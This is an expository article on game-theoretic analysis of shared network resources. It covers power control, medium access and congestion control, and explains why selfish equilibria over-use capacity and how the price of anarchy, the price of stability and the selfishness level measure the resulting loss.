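# Over-use of shared resources at Nash equilibrium in communication networks

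## Shared channels, powers and queues as games

The users of a communication network share resources such as a band of radio frequencies, a cable, or the memory in which a router (a machine that passes data from one link to the next) holds data until the outgoing link is free. The data travel as packets, short blocks that each carry a destination address. In the old telephone network, a central operator set capacity aside for each call. The Internet and Wi-Fi leave much of that job to the machines at the edge of the network. Each sender sets when, how strongly and how fast it transmits, and how well those settings work depends on what the other senders are doing at the time.

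Networks let senders choose their own settings because central control does not scale, as Maillé and Tuffin explain in *Why using Game Theory in communication networks* (2012). But settings that suit each sender separately can together cause more collisions, interference or delay than any of them would want, so all of them get worse service than the same equipment could give. Engineers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other parties' decisions.

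The word "user" is ambiguous here, because a person owns the laptop but its software sets the sending rate from second to second. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker deliberately uses the term loosely for whatever entity controls the behaviour. That usage works for radios as well as queues.

### When, how strongly and how fast to send

On a common radio channel, a receiver can usually make sense of only one transmission at a time. If two nearby devices transmit at the same moment, their packets collide and both are typically lost. Medium access control is the set of rules that devices on a channel use to decide when to transmit. Under ALOHA, an early and simple scheme, a device with a packet to send transmits in each time slot with some probability. A Wi-Fi device listens first, then waits a random number of slots after the channel falls silent before transmitting. In the game, each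 user chooses the transmission probability under ALOHA or the typical length of the wait under Wi-Fi. A device that transmits more often wins more slots, but it also causes collisions in more of the slots where another device would have succeeded.

Two radios can also transmit at once and both succeed, provided that neither drowns out the other. This depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver divided by the combined power of all other signals and background noise. A higher SINR means fewer errors, so more packets arrive intact. *Energy-Efficient Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks* (Meshkati, Poor and Schwartz, 2007) studies power control, the choice of how strongly to transmit, for phones that all transmit to one base station. When a phone uses more power, it raises its own SINR but drains its battery faster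 and interferes more with every other phone's signal. A phone close to the base station can swamp one far away even at modest power.

Flow control is the choice of how fast to send data into a shared link. Packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in a queue, which most routers serve first in, first out (FIFO), regardless of sender. In Shenker's model, users send packets at random moments, at average rates r₁, r₂ and so on, and the link takes one unit of time on average to serve each packet. Under FIFO, the average time a packet spends at the link, including waiting and service, is 1/(1 − R), where R is the sum of all the rates. If two users each send at a rate of 0.25, R is 0.5 and the average time is 2 units. If one of them raises its rate to 0.65, R becomes 0.9 and the average rises to 10 units for both users, although the other changed nothing.

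Real queues have finite memory, so heavy sending also causes packet loss. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which governs a large part of Internet traffic, includes congestion control, the rules for how a sender speeds up and slows down. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst) describes how a sender using either of two standard versions, Reno or CUBIC, keeps increasing its rate at a FIFO queue until the memory is full and the router has to drop packets. The resulting queue delays every connection that shares the bottleneck, including a video call that sends very little.

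### Two transmitters and two power levels

A game, in the technical sense, has three parts. There are players, which here are the users. Each player has a set of strategies, the options open to it. And each player has a utility, a number that says how well an outcome serves that player, given everybody's choices. (In simple games the utility also goes by the name of payoff.)

Power control shows most of the problem in a small example. Two transmitters each send to their own receiver, using either normal power (1) or high power (2). Each signal is a quarter as strong at the other receiver as at its own, and background noise is negligible. If both use normal power, each signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4. If one switches to high power, its SINR doubles to 8 and the other's halves to 2. If both switch, both SINRs return to 4 and both batteries drain twice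 as fast.

Now let the utility be 2 × log₂(SINR) minus the power used, so that each doubling of the SINR is worth 2 points and each unit of power costs 1. Meshkati and colleagues list a close relative of this formula, a logarithm of the SINR less an amount proportional to power, among the usual choices. The four possible outcomes then have these payoffs, with transmitter 1's number first:

| | Transmitter 2: normal | Transmitter 2: high |
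|---|---|---|
| **Transmitter 1: normal** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Transmitter 1: high** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest utility when the other players' strategies stay fixed. Transmitter 1's best response is high power whichever power transmitter 2 uses. If transmitter 2 uses normal power, transmitter 1 gets 3 from normal and 4 from high. If transmitter 2 uses high power, transmitter 1 gets 1 from normal and 2 from high. Because the table is symmetric, transmitter 2's best response is also always high power.

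A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, for two players, the pair (s₁*, s₂*) is an equilibrium if u₁(s₁*, s₂*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂*) for every strategy s₁ that player 1 could use instead, and likewise for player 2. In a small table one can find it by visiting each cell and asking whether either player would gain by moving alone:

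- Both normal (3, 3): either transmitter can go from 3 to 4 by switching to high, so this is not an equilibrium.
- One high, one normal (4, 1): the transmitter on normal can go from 1 to 2 by switching to high, so neither of the two lopsided cells is an equilibrium.
- Both high (2, 2): a transmitter that switches back to normal alone drops from 2 to 1. Neither gains by moving, and this is the only equilibrium.

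Maillé and Tuffin present the same game with payoffs in words ("win much", "lose") and credit it to a 2010 thesis by Gaoning He. It has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

At the equilibrium, each transmitter gets 2, although both could get 3. Moving from both high to both normal is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one user better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. The cell with both on normal is Pareto efficient, but so are the two lopsided cells, because any move away from them hurts the transmitter that gets 4. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weak test, and it does not measure fairness. The improvement requires both transmitters to switch together, which does not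 happen when each decides separately.

The social optimum is the set of choices that maximises joint welfare, so a planner must first choose a measure of joint welfare. With the plain sum of payoffs, the total is 6 when both transmitters use normal power, 5 when only one uses high power, and 4 when both do. The optimum is then for both to use normal power, and the ratio of 6 to 4 is an example of the price of anarchy. A different measure can give a different optimum. *Understanding Game Theory via Wireless Power Control* (Bacci, Sanguinetti and Luise, 2015) uses a weighted sum, so that a network can count some users, such as the licensed users of a band, for more than others. In the table above, a planner who gives transmitter 1 more than two thirds of the weight would prefer transmitter 1 on high power and its neighbour on normal.

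Shenker objects to any summing of utilities. In that model a utility only ranks outcomes for one user, so adding one user's number to another's has no meaning. The objection is strong when utility stands for human satisfaction but much weaker when it stands for throughput, because megabits per second can be added across users. A Pareto improvement can be identified without adding utilities, which makes it the safer criterion when users' utilities may not be in comparable units.

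*Game Theory in Wireless Networks* (Felegyhazi and Hubaux, 2006) describes a medium access game in which two devices each choose whether to transmit in a single slot. A device gains 1 if its packet gets through and loses a small amount c whenever it transmits. If both transmit, their packets collide and neither gets through. Each device's best response is to do the opposite of the other. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one device transmits and the other stays quiet, and both are Pareto efficient.

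The same game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random between its options with fixed probabilities. Each device transmits with probability 1 − c. The other device is then quiet with probability c, so an attempt earns c on average and costs c, and neither device can gain by changing its probability. With c = 0.1, both transmit 90% of the time. They collide in 81% of the slots and get a packet through in only 18%. Each has an average payoff of zero. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. A game can have several equilibria, and they can differ greatly in quality.

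### Why engineers treat devices as selfish

In this literature, a selfish user optimises its own measure of success without aiming to harm others. *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, a study of cheating in Wi-Fi by Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues, explicitly describes its cheaters as willing to hurt other users only when they themselves benefit. A jammer aims to make someone else's transmission fail, so modelling it requires a different game.

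One reason to assume that devices act selfishly is that their owners can alter them. Čagalj and colleagues note that Wi-Fi adapters have become increasingly programmable, so a user can shorten the random wait that the standard prescribes and take a larger share of the channel. They do not count how many users do this. A device can also be selfish without breaking any rule. Tan and Guttag (2026), in *The 802.11 MAC Protocol Leads to Inefficient Equilibria*, point out that the Wi-Fi standard lets each sender pick its own data rate and packet size, so a sender can maximise its own throughput while fully complying with the standard.

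On the wired Internet the evidence is firmer, because the senders' choices are on record. Shenker observed that many applications already bypassed TCP and controlled their own rates, and counted opening several connections at once as cheating, even though it looks harmless. CUBIC appeared in a research publication in 2008 and became the default in Linux. According to Duke and Fairhurst, it already ran in a significant fraction of TCP connections before anyone submitted it to the Internet's standards body in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. Google developed BBR, a rival rule, internally and deployed it widely while the specification was still a draft. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) describes CUBIC as the dominant algorithm today and reports that google.com and YouTube use the third version of BBR. These cases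 show that whoever runs the sending machine decides how it behaves, but not that the designers set out to take capacity from other people.

Network operators also compete for shared spectrum. Lasaulce, Debbah and Altman (2009), in *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games*, remark that regulators "naturally created a game" when they opened some radio bands to unlicensed use. The 2.4 GHz band has room for only three Wi-Fi channels that do not overlap, so neighbouring offices and flats end up on the same one, and nobody manages all of their networks. Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Specialized Wireless Networks Using an ML-Driven Radio Interface*, list competing networks as one of three uses for radios that would develop their own transmission rules through machine learning. *Impact of Geographical Separation on Spectrum Sharing Markets* (2024) models two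 providers with partly overlapping coverage in one band, each choosing how many customers to serve, and proves that this game always has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

Many engineers find the assumption that users are selfish too gloomy and would rather count on cooperation, since a common rule that everybody follows can reach efficient outcomes that selfish users miss. Shenker objects, mostly on practical grounds, that a universal rule would require knowing each user's preferences in advance, would become outdated as applications change, and would fail once some users began to cheat. Selfish adjustment needs far less information. A sender can raise its rate a little, check whether the service improved, and then continue or reverse the change, without knowing anything about the other users or even how many there are. If this process settles down, it does so at a Nash equilibrium.

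Felegyhazi and Hubaux concede that the assumption of rational players is often questionable for living creatures, but they think it captures most interactions in computer networks if the utility is the right one. A phone that maximises throughput and one that maximises bits per joule of battery energy will choose different powers on the same channel, so the equilibrium depends on the utility.

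## Why each user's best choice adds up to too much

The two transmitters that both chose high power had only two settings each, but most network settings vary smoothly. A sender can raise its rate by 1%, or transmit in 31% of the slots instead of 30%. For smooth settings such as rates, powers and transmission probabilities, a short calculation with derivatives shows why selfish users tend to use too much of a shared resource.

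### A small cut by everyone

Suppose that user i picks a level of use xᵢ, and that its utility uᵢ depends on everybody's levels. The derivative ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ is the change in user i's utility per unit of extra use by user j, when all other levels stay the same. The argument has three premises:

- Users get in each other's way, so ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ is negative whenever i and j are different users.
- Each user sits at a smooth peak of its own utility, so ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0. This is true at any Nash equilibrium where the users' choices lie strictly inside the allowed range (an interior equilibrium) and utility has no jumps or kinks. With a positive slope the user would gain by using slightly more, and with a negative slope by using slightly less.
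- Each user looks only at its own utility. The harm that user i does to user j, ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ, plays no part in user i's choice. Economists call such an effect an externality.

Now let every user cut its use by the same small amount ε. User i's utility changes by about

Δuᵢ ≈ −ε × ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ − ε × (sum of ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ over all other users j).

The first term is zero because user i's choice already maximized its own payoff. The second is positive because every derivative in the sum is negative. The approximation leaves out terms in ε², which are much smaller than the second term when ε is small. Each user therefore loses almost nothing from its own cut and gains more from everyone else's, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient.

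A standard example appears in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011). Each user takes a fraction xᵢ of a resource and gets a payoff uᵢ = xᵢ(1 − X), where X is the total taken, or 0 if X exceeds 1. With two users, user 1's payoff peaks where 1 − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0. The same condition holds for user 2 with the roles swapped, so at equilibrium each takes 1/3 and gets 1/9, or 0.1111. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Network Models* (2018) derives the same equilibrium for two competing firms that choose how much to produce. From the users' equilibrium, user 1 loses 0.0001 if it alone cuts back by 0.01, but gains 0.0033 if user 2 alone does so. If both cut back by 0.01, each gets 0.1142.

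A planner who maximises the sum of the utilities would also count the marginal effect of x₁ on user 2's utility, which is −x₂. The planner's condition is therefore 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 0, which gives a total of 1/2 instead of the 2/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

The common name for this pattern comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons," which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herds grow until the grass is gone. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, applied the name to packet networks. A computer gets a larger share of a FIFO queue by sending more packets. When all of them do so, packets can wait so long that they expire, and total throughput can drop to zero. Unlike overgrazed land, which may take years to recover, a radio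 channel recovers as soon as users cut back.

Kameda and Altman (2008) describe a general class of shared-resource games whose equilibria are Pareto-inefficient. They apply it to flow control, for which Shenker had already proved similar theorems.

### When a premise fails

Other people's use can also be helpful. *Exploring Network Economics* (Chiu and Ng, 2011) describes network effects, where each additional user makes a network more valuable to everybody on it. It also discusses peer-to-peer file sharing, in which some people download without uploading. An upload benefits others, which reverses the sign in the calculation, so selfish users upload too little and everyone would gain if everyone uploaded slightly more. If users have no effect on each other, as on well-separated frequencies, selfish choices cause no loss.

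A user may also be at the limit of its allowed range. Suppose the two transmitters can choose any power between 1 and 2, with the same utility as before, 2 × log₂(SINR) minus power. The derivative of transmitter 1's utility with respect to its own power p₁ is 2/(p₁ ln 2) − 1. At the maximum power this is still about 0.44, so the transmitter would raise its power further if it could, and a small cut lowers its utility by about 0.44 per unit of power. The same cut by its neighbour raises its utility by about 1.44 per unit. A joint cut still benefits both, but showing this now requires comparing the gain with the loss.

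An example in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1983) shows that the comparison can also go the other way. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Each has an ideal pair of numbers and loses utility with the squared distance of the actual pair from the ideal. If the numbers are levels of use, and each user would ideally use 0.4 itself and have the other use 0.2, both choose 0.4 at equilibrium. Both would be happier at 0.3 each, where the squared distance is 0.02 instead of 0.04.

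Now suppose each user would ideally use 2 and have the other use 0.5. Both choose 1, the most they can. For each unit that both cut, each would lose 2 from its own lower use and gain only 1 from the other's. This equilibrium is Pareto efficient, even though each user would still like the other to use less. Small changes to the ideal amounts do not alter that.

Dubey's theorem shows that in almost all games with smooth payoffs, a Nash equilibrium can be Pareto efficient only if at least one player is at a vertex of its strategy set. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs is enough to remove any exception. A vertex is the lowest or highest rate allowed when a player chooses a sending rate, or picking one option for certain when a player can choose at random between options. The theorem does not require that players harm each other, so it also covers equilibria with too little use.

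When each user's utility is linear in its own choice, equilibria are often at vertices, where every user's choice is at one end of its allowed range. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) models a channel that works much like Wi-Fi, with utility equal to throughput minus a charge for power. Users normally either stay silent or transmit all the time. They cannot all transmit all the time at equilibrium, because a user whose neighbour never stops transmitting would only waste power by transmitting too.

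The model also has an unstable equilibrium in between, where identical users all transmit with the same probability. The single-slot game with a transmission cost of 0.1 is similar. At its mixed equilibrium, both devices transmit 90% of the time and get an average payoff of zero. If both dropped to 89%, each would get 0.0089. But if one transmitted slightly more than 90% of the time, the other's best response would be to stop completely. The derivative argument is correct at the 90% point, but real devices may not stay there for long.

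Utility can also be a step function of SINR. A voice call needs a certain SINR and gains nothing from a higher one, so each phone uses the lowest power that keeps its call going, and the Nash equilibrium is efficient.

The third premise, that users ignore the harm they do to others, fails when one owner controls all the devices. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides mention United Airlines, which would take into account the congestion that its own operations cause. Someone who controlled both users in the example with utility xᵢ(1 − X) would choose a total of 1/2.

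Suppose that each user adds the other's utility to its own with a weight a between 0 and 1. User 1's best choice then satisfies 1 − 2x₁ − (1 + a)x₂ = 0, and at equilibrium each user takes 1/(3 + a). That is 0.333 for a = 0, 0.286 for a = 0.5, and 0.25, the planner's choice, for a = 1. Over-use therefore shrinks as a increases and disappears only at a = 1.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* reaches a similar result by adding a multiple of the total welfare to each player's own payoff. In this game, no finite multiple makes the players choose a social optimum, because a player's own payoff counts both directly and within the total, so it always weighs more than anyone else's.

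### How much too much, and whose share

The derivative argument shows that all users could gain if each used less, but not how far the equilibrium is from the optimum. In the same game with n users, each takes 1/(n + 1) at equilibrium, and the utilities add up to n/(n + 1)². The planner's total is 1/4 for any n. Two selfish users therefore get 11% less than the optimum, and nine get 64% less.

A planner would not necessarily cut every user's share. In this game, the sum of the users' payoffs is highest when their shares total 1/2, however that total is split. Shares of 0.4 and 0.1 give the same sum as 0.25 each, and the first user then takes more than its equilibrium share of 1/3.

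Differences between users can make this extreme. If user 1's utility is doubled to 2x₁(1 − X), the equilibrium is still 1/3 each, because doubling a curve does not move its peak. But a planner who maximises the plain sum gives the whole 1/2 to user 1 and nothing to user 2. Compared with the equilibrium, total use falls, user 1's use rises, and user 2 is worse off. Shenker's doubt about adding utilities is whether such a doubling means anything. A small equal cut from the equilibrium avoids the problem, since it benefits both users whether or not one of them has a doubled utility.

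### Problems that look like over-use

Selfish users can also crowd onto the best of several resources while their total use stays the same. Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, study users who divide a fixed amount of work among servers of different speeds. If a server can handle μ jobs per unit of time and receives λ, the cost to a user of sending slightly more work there is

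1/(μ − λ) + (the user's own load on the server)/(μ − λ)².

The first part is the time the extra job takes, and the second is the delay it causes to the user's other jobs. A planner would replace the user's own load with the whole load λ. The difference is the same kind of externality as before, but total use cannot rise here, so users instead send too much of their work to the fast servers.

In one worked example, two users each send 4 jobs per unit of time to servers that can handle 8.5 and 0.6. At equilibrium the fast server gets 7.656 of the 8 jobs, against 7.631 at the optimum, and the total delay is 0.335% higher. In another, each user sends 3.25 jobs and both leave the slow server idle, while a planner would send it 0.054, so the total delay is 0.396% higher than at the optimum.

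Kishor and Niyogi describe the tragedy of the commons as ending in "the system's doom", which is too strong for a loss of a third of one percent. They prove that the loss has no upper limit, but the proof uses one fast server, many very slow ones, a very large number of small users and a load close to total capacity. Selfish users cause about 3.3 times the optimal delay with 10 servers at about 95% of capacity, and about 29 times with 100 servers at 99.5%.

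Users can also fail to coordinate, even when nobody sends anything extra. *Coordination games over Collision Channels* (Altman, Jiménez and colleagues, 2008) considers two mobiles and two channels. Each mobile sends one packet, which gets through if the other mobile uses the other channel. Using different channels is an equilibrium, and both packets always get through. Both mobiles picking a channel at random with equal odds is also an equilibrium, because each then succeeds half the time whichever channel it picks.

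The derivative argument gives no gain here because, while one mobile's odds are even, a slight shift in the other's odds has no first-order effect on either of them. The mobiles need to agree on who goes where, and transmitting less would not help them.

If K mobiles each pick one of K channels at random, each succeeds with probability (1 − 1/K)^(K−1), which falls towards 37% as K grows. (The paper prints an extra factor of 1/K, which does not fit its own result for two mobiles.) Fixing each mobile's channel in advance would not solve the problem either. With two channels and half of all mobiles fixed to each, two mobiles that met at random would still be on the same channel half the time.

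Sometimes an additional option makes everyone worse off. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can increase every driver's travel time. Altman, Kamble and Kameda find a similar effect in radio in *A Braess Type Paradox in Power Control Over Interference Channels* (2008). Each mobile has a nearby base station and can also reach its neighbour's, with a weaker signal, on another frequency. It divides a fixed amount of power between the two stations, and its throughput is proportional to the sum of its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratios (SINRs).

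Suppose two mobiles each have a total power of 1, with noise of 0.1 and a signal gain of 1 to the mobile's own station and 0.5 to the other's. If each sends all its power to its own station, each gets a throughput of 10 units. There is also an equilibrium in which each sends 16% of its power to its own station and 84% to the other's, and each gets only 1.9. Without the links to each other's stations, both would be certain to get 10. This is not over-use, because total power is the same in both cases.

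This paradox is weaker than the one with roads because the good outcome remains an equilibrium after the link is added, and the bad one is unstable. If one mobile sent slightly more than 16% of its power to its own station, the other's best response would be to send all of its power to its own, and the two would end up at 10. With slightly less than 16%, they would settle on a third equilibrium, where each mobile uses only the other's station and gets 5.

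Unfairness is a separate problem from over-use. In *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008), users choose a transmission probability on one channel and face no penalty for transmitting. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium exactly when at least one user transmits with probability 1. If one user does so and the others stay silent, a packet gets through in every slot, but that user has the entire channel. If two users do so, no packets get through. The paper describes the equilibrium payoffs as "either inefficient or unfair". Over-use can also be perfectly fair, as with the two users who each take 1/3.

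The argument for a joint cut does not apply to deliberate jamming, because the cut would leave the jammer worse off. Nagle distinguishes selfish behavior from malicious behavior in packet networks. A computer that sends too much for its own benefit is badly behaved, and better rules at the switch can give it a reason to slow down. A computer that forges many source addresses to look like many computers is malicious, and Nagle leaves that problem to network security.

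## How the gap is measured

Users lose a third of one percent at some of the selfish equilibria above and nearly everything at others. Researchers have proposed several measures of such losses, which can give very different results for the same game. The differences are easiest to see in a single queue whose users each want high throughput and low delay.

### A queue whose users want throughput and speed

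Suppose that N users share Shenker's queue, except that the link serves m packets per second on average instead of 1. User i sends xᵢ packets per second and X is the total, so the average packet spends 1/(m − X) seconds at the link. Each user maximises its throughput divided by this delay:

uᵢ = xᵢ(m − X).

Engineers call this ratio "power", although it is unrelated to transmit power. Tsai and Kleinrock (2025), in *Computer network optimization using the power metric for multiple flows*, credit the ratio to Giessler and explain its name by analogy with physics, where power is energy divided by time. For a single user the ratio peaks at x = m/2, so it is best to keep the link busy half the time. This assumes that packet lengths vary randomly. If all packets take equally long to send, the ratio peaks at 59% of capacity.

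With N users, the slope of user i's utility in its own rate is m − X − xᵢ. At an equilibrium the slope is zero, so xᵢ = m − X for every user. All users therefore send at the same rate x, and x = m − Nx gives

xᵢ = m/(N + 1).

At Nash equilibrium, each of the N users takes 1/(N + 1) of the capacity m, and the same share stays idle. A planner who maximises the sum of the utilities, X(m − X), sets total use X to m/2 and leaves half the capacity idle.

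With m = 1 this is the game xᵢ(1 − X) from the previous section. Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari (2011), in *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues*, count Bharath-Kumar and Jaffe's work among the earliest versions of it in flow control. Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris (1991), in *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control*, showed that the Nash equilibrium is Pareto inefficient in networks of M/M/1 queues. Douligeris and Mazumdar (1992), in *A Game Theoretic Perspective to Flow-Control in Telecommunication Networks*, compared a Pareto-efficient solution with the Nash equilibrium and with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one user (the leader) commits to a rate and the others (the followers) respond. With two users and m = 1, the leader sends 1/2 and the follower sends 1/4. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the leader's payoff rises from 0.111 to 0.125, the follower's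 falls from 0.111 to 0.0625, and total traffic rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

### Over-use ratio, price of anarchy and price of stability

The over-use ratio is total use at equilibrium divided by total use at the social optimum. In the queue game it is Nm/(N + 1) divided by m/2, which equals 2N/(N + 1).

The other two ratios compare welfare. In the late 1990s Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou asked in *Worst-case Equilibria* how much performance a network loses when nobody coordinates its users. Computer scientists already had ratios for how much an algorithm loses by lacking information or computing time, and the paper treats lack of coordination as the same kind of loss. The price of anarchy is welfare at the social optimum divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Both equal 1 when selfish use causes no loss. Some authors, including Roughgarden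 and Tardos (2007) in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, invert the fraction, so that the ratio is at most 1 in payoff games.

As long as total traffic stays below capacity, the queue game has only one equilibrium and the two prices coincide. Each user gets m²/(N + 1)² there, so the users together get Nm²/(N + 1)². The planner's total is m²/4, and the ratio is

price of anarchy = (N + 1)²/(4N).

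| Users | Capacity in use | Over-use ratio | Delay, relative to optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.82 | 5.5 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.98 | 50.5 | 25.5 |

The over-use ratio never reaches 2, because the link cannot carry more than m and the planner already uses half of that. The loss of welfare has no upper limit. Going from 10 users to 100 adds only 9% to total traffic, but it removes most of the remaining idle capacity, on which the delay depends. An over-use ratio close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that selfish use does little harm to welfare.

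With ten users, the link carries 1.8 times as many packets at equilibrium as at the optimum, and each packet takes 5.5 times as long. The equilibrium therefore achieves 1.8/5.5, or about one third, of the optimal welfare. Users who cared only about throughput would prefer the equilibrium to the optimum.

Gai and colleagues vary how heavily users weigh throughput, using the utility xᵢ^α(m − X). For ten users, the price of anarchy is 2.5 at α = 0.5 and 34 at α = 2. The second number exaggerates the damage from over-use because, at α = 2, a planner maximising total utility gives the whole link to one user. If all ten had to keep equal rates, the best joint cut would raise each user's utility by a factor of 3.4. The remaining factor of ten comes from favouring one user.

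The price of anarchy is most useful when it can be bounded for a whole class of networks. Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate this with an example by the economist Arthur Pigou. Traffic chooses between a link that always takes 1 unit of time and a link that takes as long as the fraction of traffic on it. At equilibrium all traffic takes the second link and needs 1 unit, whereas an even split would average 3/4, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. For selfish routing, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network whose delays rise linearly with traffic, however large, so an operator of such a network knows the most that central control could gain. The queue game has no such bound, because its price of anarchy grows roughly as N/4.

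### The equilibrium in which everyone saturates the queue

The formula xᵢ(m − X) is negative when total traffic X exceeds capacity m. In a real network, the queue would then grow without limit and the delay would become infinite, so throughput divided by delay would be zero. The larger of 0 and xᵢ(m − X) is therefore a more accurate payoff.

This small correction adds new equilibria. Suppose ten users each send at m/9. Any nine of them fill the link, so no user can get more than zero by changing its own rate. Welfare is zero, and Roughgarden and Tardos count a positive number divided by zero as infinite, so the price of anarchy rises from 3.03 to infinity. The price of stability remains 3.03. Gai and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring total traffic to stay below capacity.

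This worst case may not be typical, because users at the saturated equilibrium lose nothing by cutting back, and once enough of them do, the rest have a reason to cut back too. Whether users reach that equilibrium depends on how they adjust their use. Zhang and Douligeris (1992), in *Convergence of synchronous and asynchronous greedy algorithms in a multiclass telecommunications environment*, proved that synchronous selfish updates converge for any number of users, and gave exact conditions under which asynchronous updates converge. Their proof extends a theorem on Gauss–Seidel methods, which update one variable at a time.

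The equilibrium that users reach depends on the order in which they update. If ten silent users take turns, the first moves to m/2, the second to m/4 and so on, and after enough rounds all settle at m/11. If all ten respond to the empty link simultaneously, each sends m/2 and total traffic is five times the capacity. No user can then gain by changing its rate alone, so simple selfish users can reach the worst equilibrium in a single step.

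Roughgarden and Tardos think the price of stability suits protocols because a designer can propose the best equilibrium, and selfish users will then have no reason to leave it. For the ten users at the queue, even the best equilibrium loses two thirds of the possible welfare. Roughgarden and Tardos would also like a measure for the typical equilibrium, but they wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet used one successfully because "typical" is hard to define.

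The measured gap also depends on which equilibria are counted. In the single-slot game with a transmission cost of 0.1, the best total payoff is 0.9, and both equilibria in which one device transmits and the other stays quiet achieve it. If only these equilibria count, the price of anarchy is 1. In the mixed equilibrium, both devices get an average payoff of zero, so including it makes the price of anarchy infinite.

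### The selfishness level

Both prices describe a game with its payoffs unchanged. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer ask how much the payoffs would have to change before selfish players chose a social optimum. They add α times the total welfare to every player's payoff and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium.

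In the game with two power levels, each transmitter gets 3 when both use normal power, for a total of 6. If only one switches to high power, it gets 4 and the total falls to 5. When α times the total is added to each transmitter's payoff, neither gains by switching alone if 3 + 6α is at least 4 + 5α. This holds when α is at least 1, so the selfishness level is 1.

The general test divides a player's gain from leaving the optimum by the loss to total welfare. No α smaller than this fraction can keep the player in place. In the queue game, suppose that a user who sends at rate a at the optimum raises its rate by d. The user gains d(m/2 − a − d) and the total falls by d², so the fraction is

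(m/2 − a − d)/d.

Suppose m = 1 and ten users each have a rate of 0.05. If one user raises its rate by 0.01, the fraction of total welfare that must be added to each user's payoff to cancel the gain is 44. For an increase of 0.001, it is 449. The fraction grows without limit as the step shrinks, so the selfishness level is infinite. This happens because total welfare is flat at its peak, so a tiny step barely reduces it, while the user's gain is roughly proportional to the step. Splitting the optimal total differently does not help, because at least one user always has a rate below m/2 and gains by raising it.

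The selfishness level counts only reaching the optimum exactly, so it can be infinite even when users come close. With α = 1, each user cares half as much about every other user as about themselves, and ten users would use 65% of the link and reach 92% of the optimal welfare. With α = 10 they would use 52% and reach 99.8%, but no finite α gets them exactly to the optimum. Apt and Schäfer suggest as future work a function that gives the price of stability for each α. For ten users at the queue, it falls from 3.03 at α = 0 to 1.09 at α = 1.

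A game's selfishness level is 0 exactly when its price of stability is 1. Apart from that, the two are unrelated. For any finite selfishness level above 0 and any price of stability above 1, Apt and Schäfer construct a game that has both.

### Adding utilities, and Pareto comparisons

Most papers calculate the price of anarchy from the sum of the users' utilities. Shenker rejects adding utilities because, he argues, they only rank outcomes. In the queue game, squaring every user's utility or taking its square root leaves each user's ranking of outcomes, and therefore the equilibrium, unchanged. But the price of anarchy for ten users is 1.7 with the square roots, 3.03 with the original utilities and 92 with the squares. The over-use ratio is 1.82 in all three cases.

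Roughgarden and Tardos accept the objection when payoffs only express preferences, and recommend the Pareto comparison in that case. They see no difficulty when payoffs are money or delay, which have their own units. Lasaulce and colleagues find average utility a good measure for radios that face similar propagation conditions, but warn that it can be an unfair measure of energy efficiency.

Legrand and Touati (2007), in *How to measure efficiency?*, object that the price of anarchy can be high even for a Pareto-efficient outcome, one that nobody could improve without hurting someone. In their example, a resource is worth M times as much to user 1 as to each of the others. A planner who maximises the sum of payoffs gives all of it to user 1, for a total of M. With ten users and M = 100, an equal split gives user 1 a payoff of 10 and the others 0.1 each, for a total of 10.9. The equal split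 is Pareto efficient, but the planner's total is about 9.2 times as large. *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications* (2007), by the same two researchers, shows that Nash equilibria can also be Pareto efficient and have a high price of anarchy, in a theoretical model of applications that compete for computers.

One alternative is the selfishness degradation factor, the largest factor by which all users' payoffs could rise at once. It compares each user's payoff only with that user's own payoff at equilibrium, so it does not require adding utilities across users. At the queue, if ten users all cut their rates from m/11 to m/20, each user's payoff would rise by a factor of 3.03, and no other change would give the user who gains least a larger factor. The selfishness degradation factor therefore equals the price of anarchy, so the loss in this game does not depend on trading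 one user's payoff against another's.

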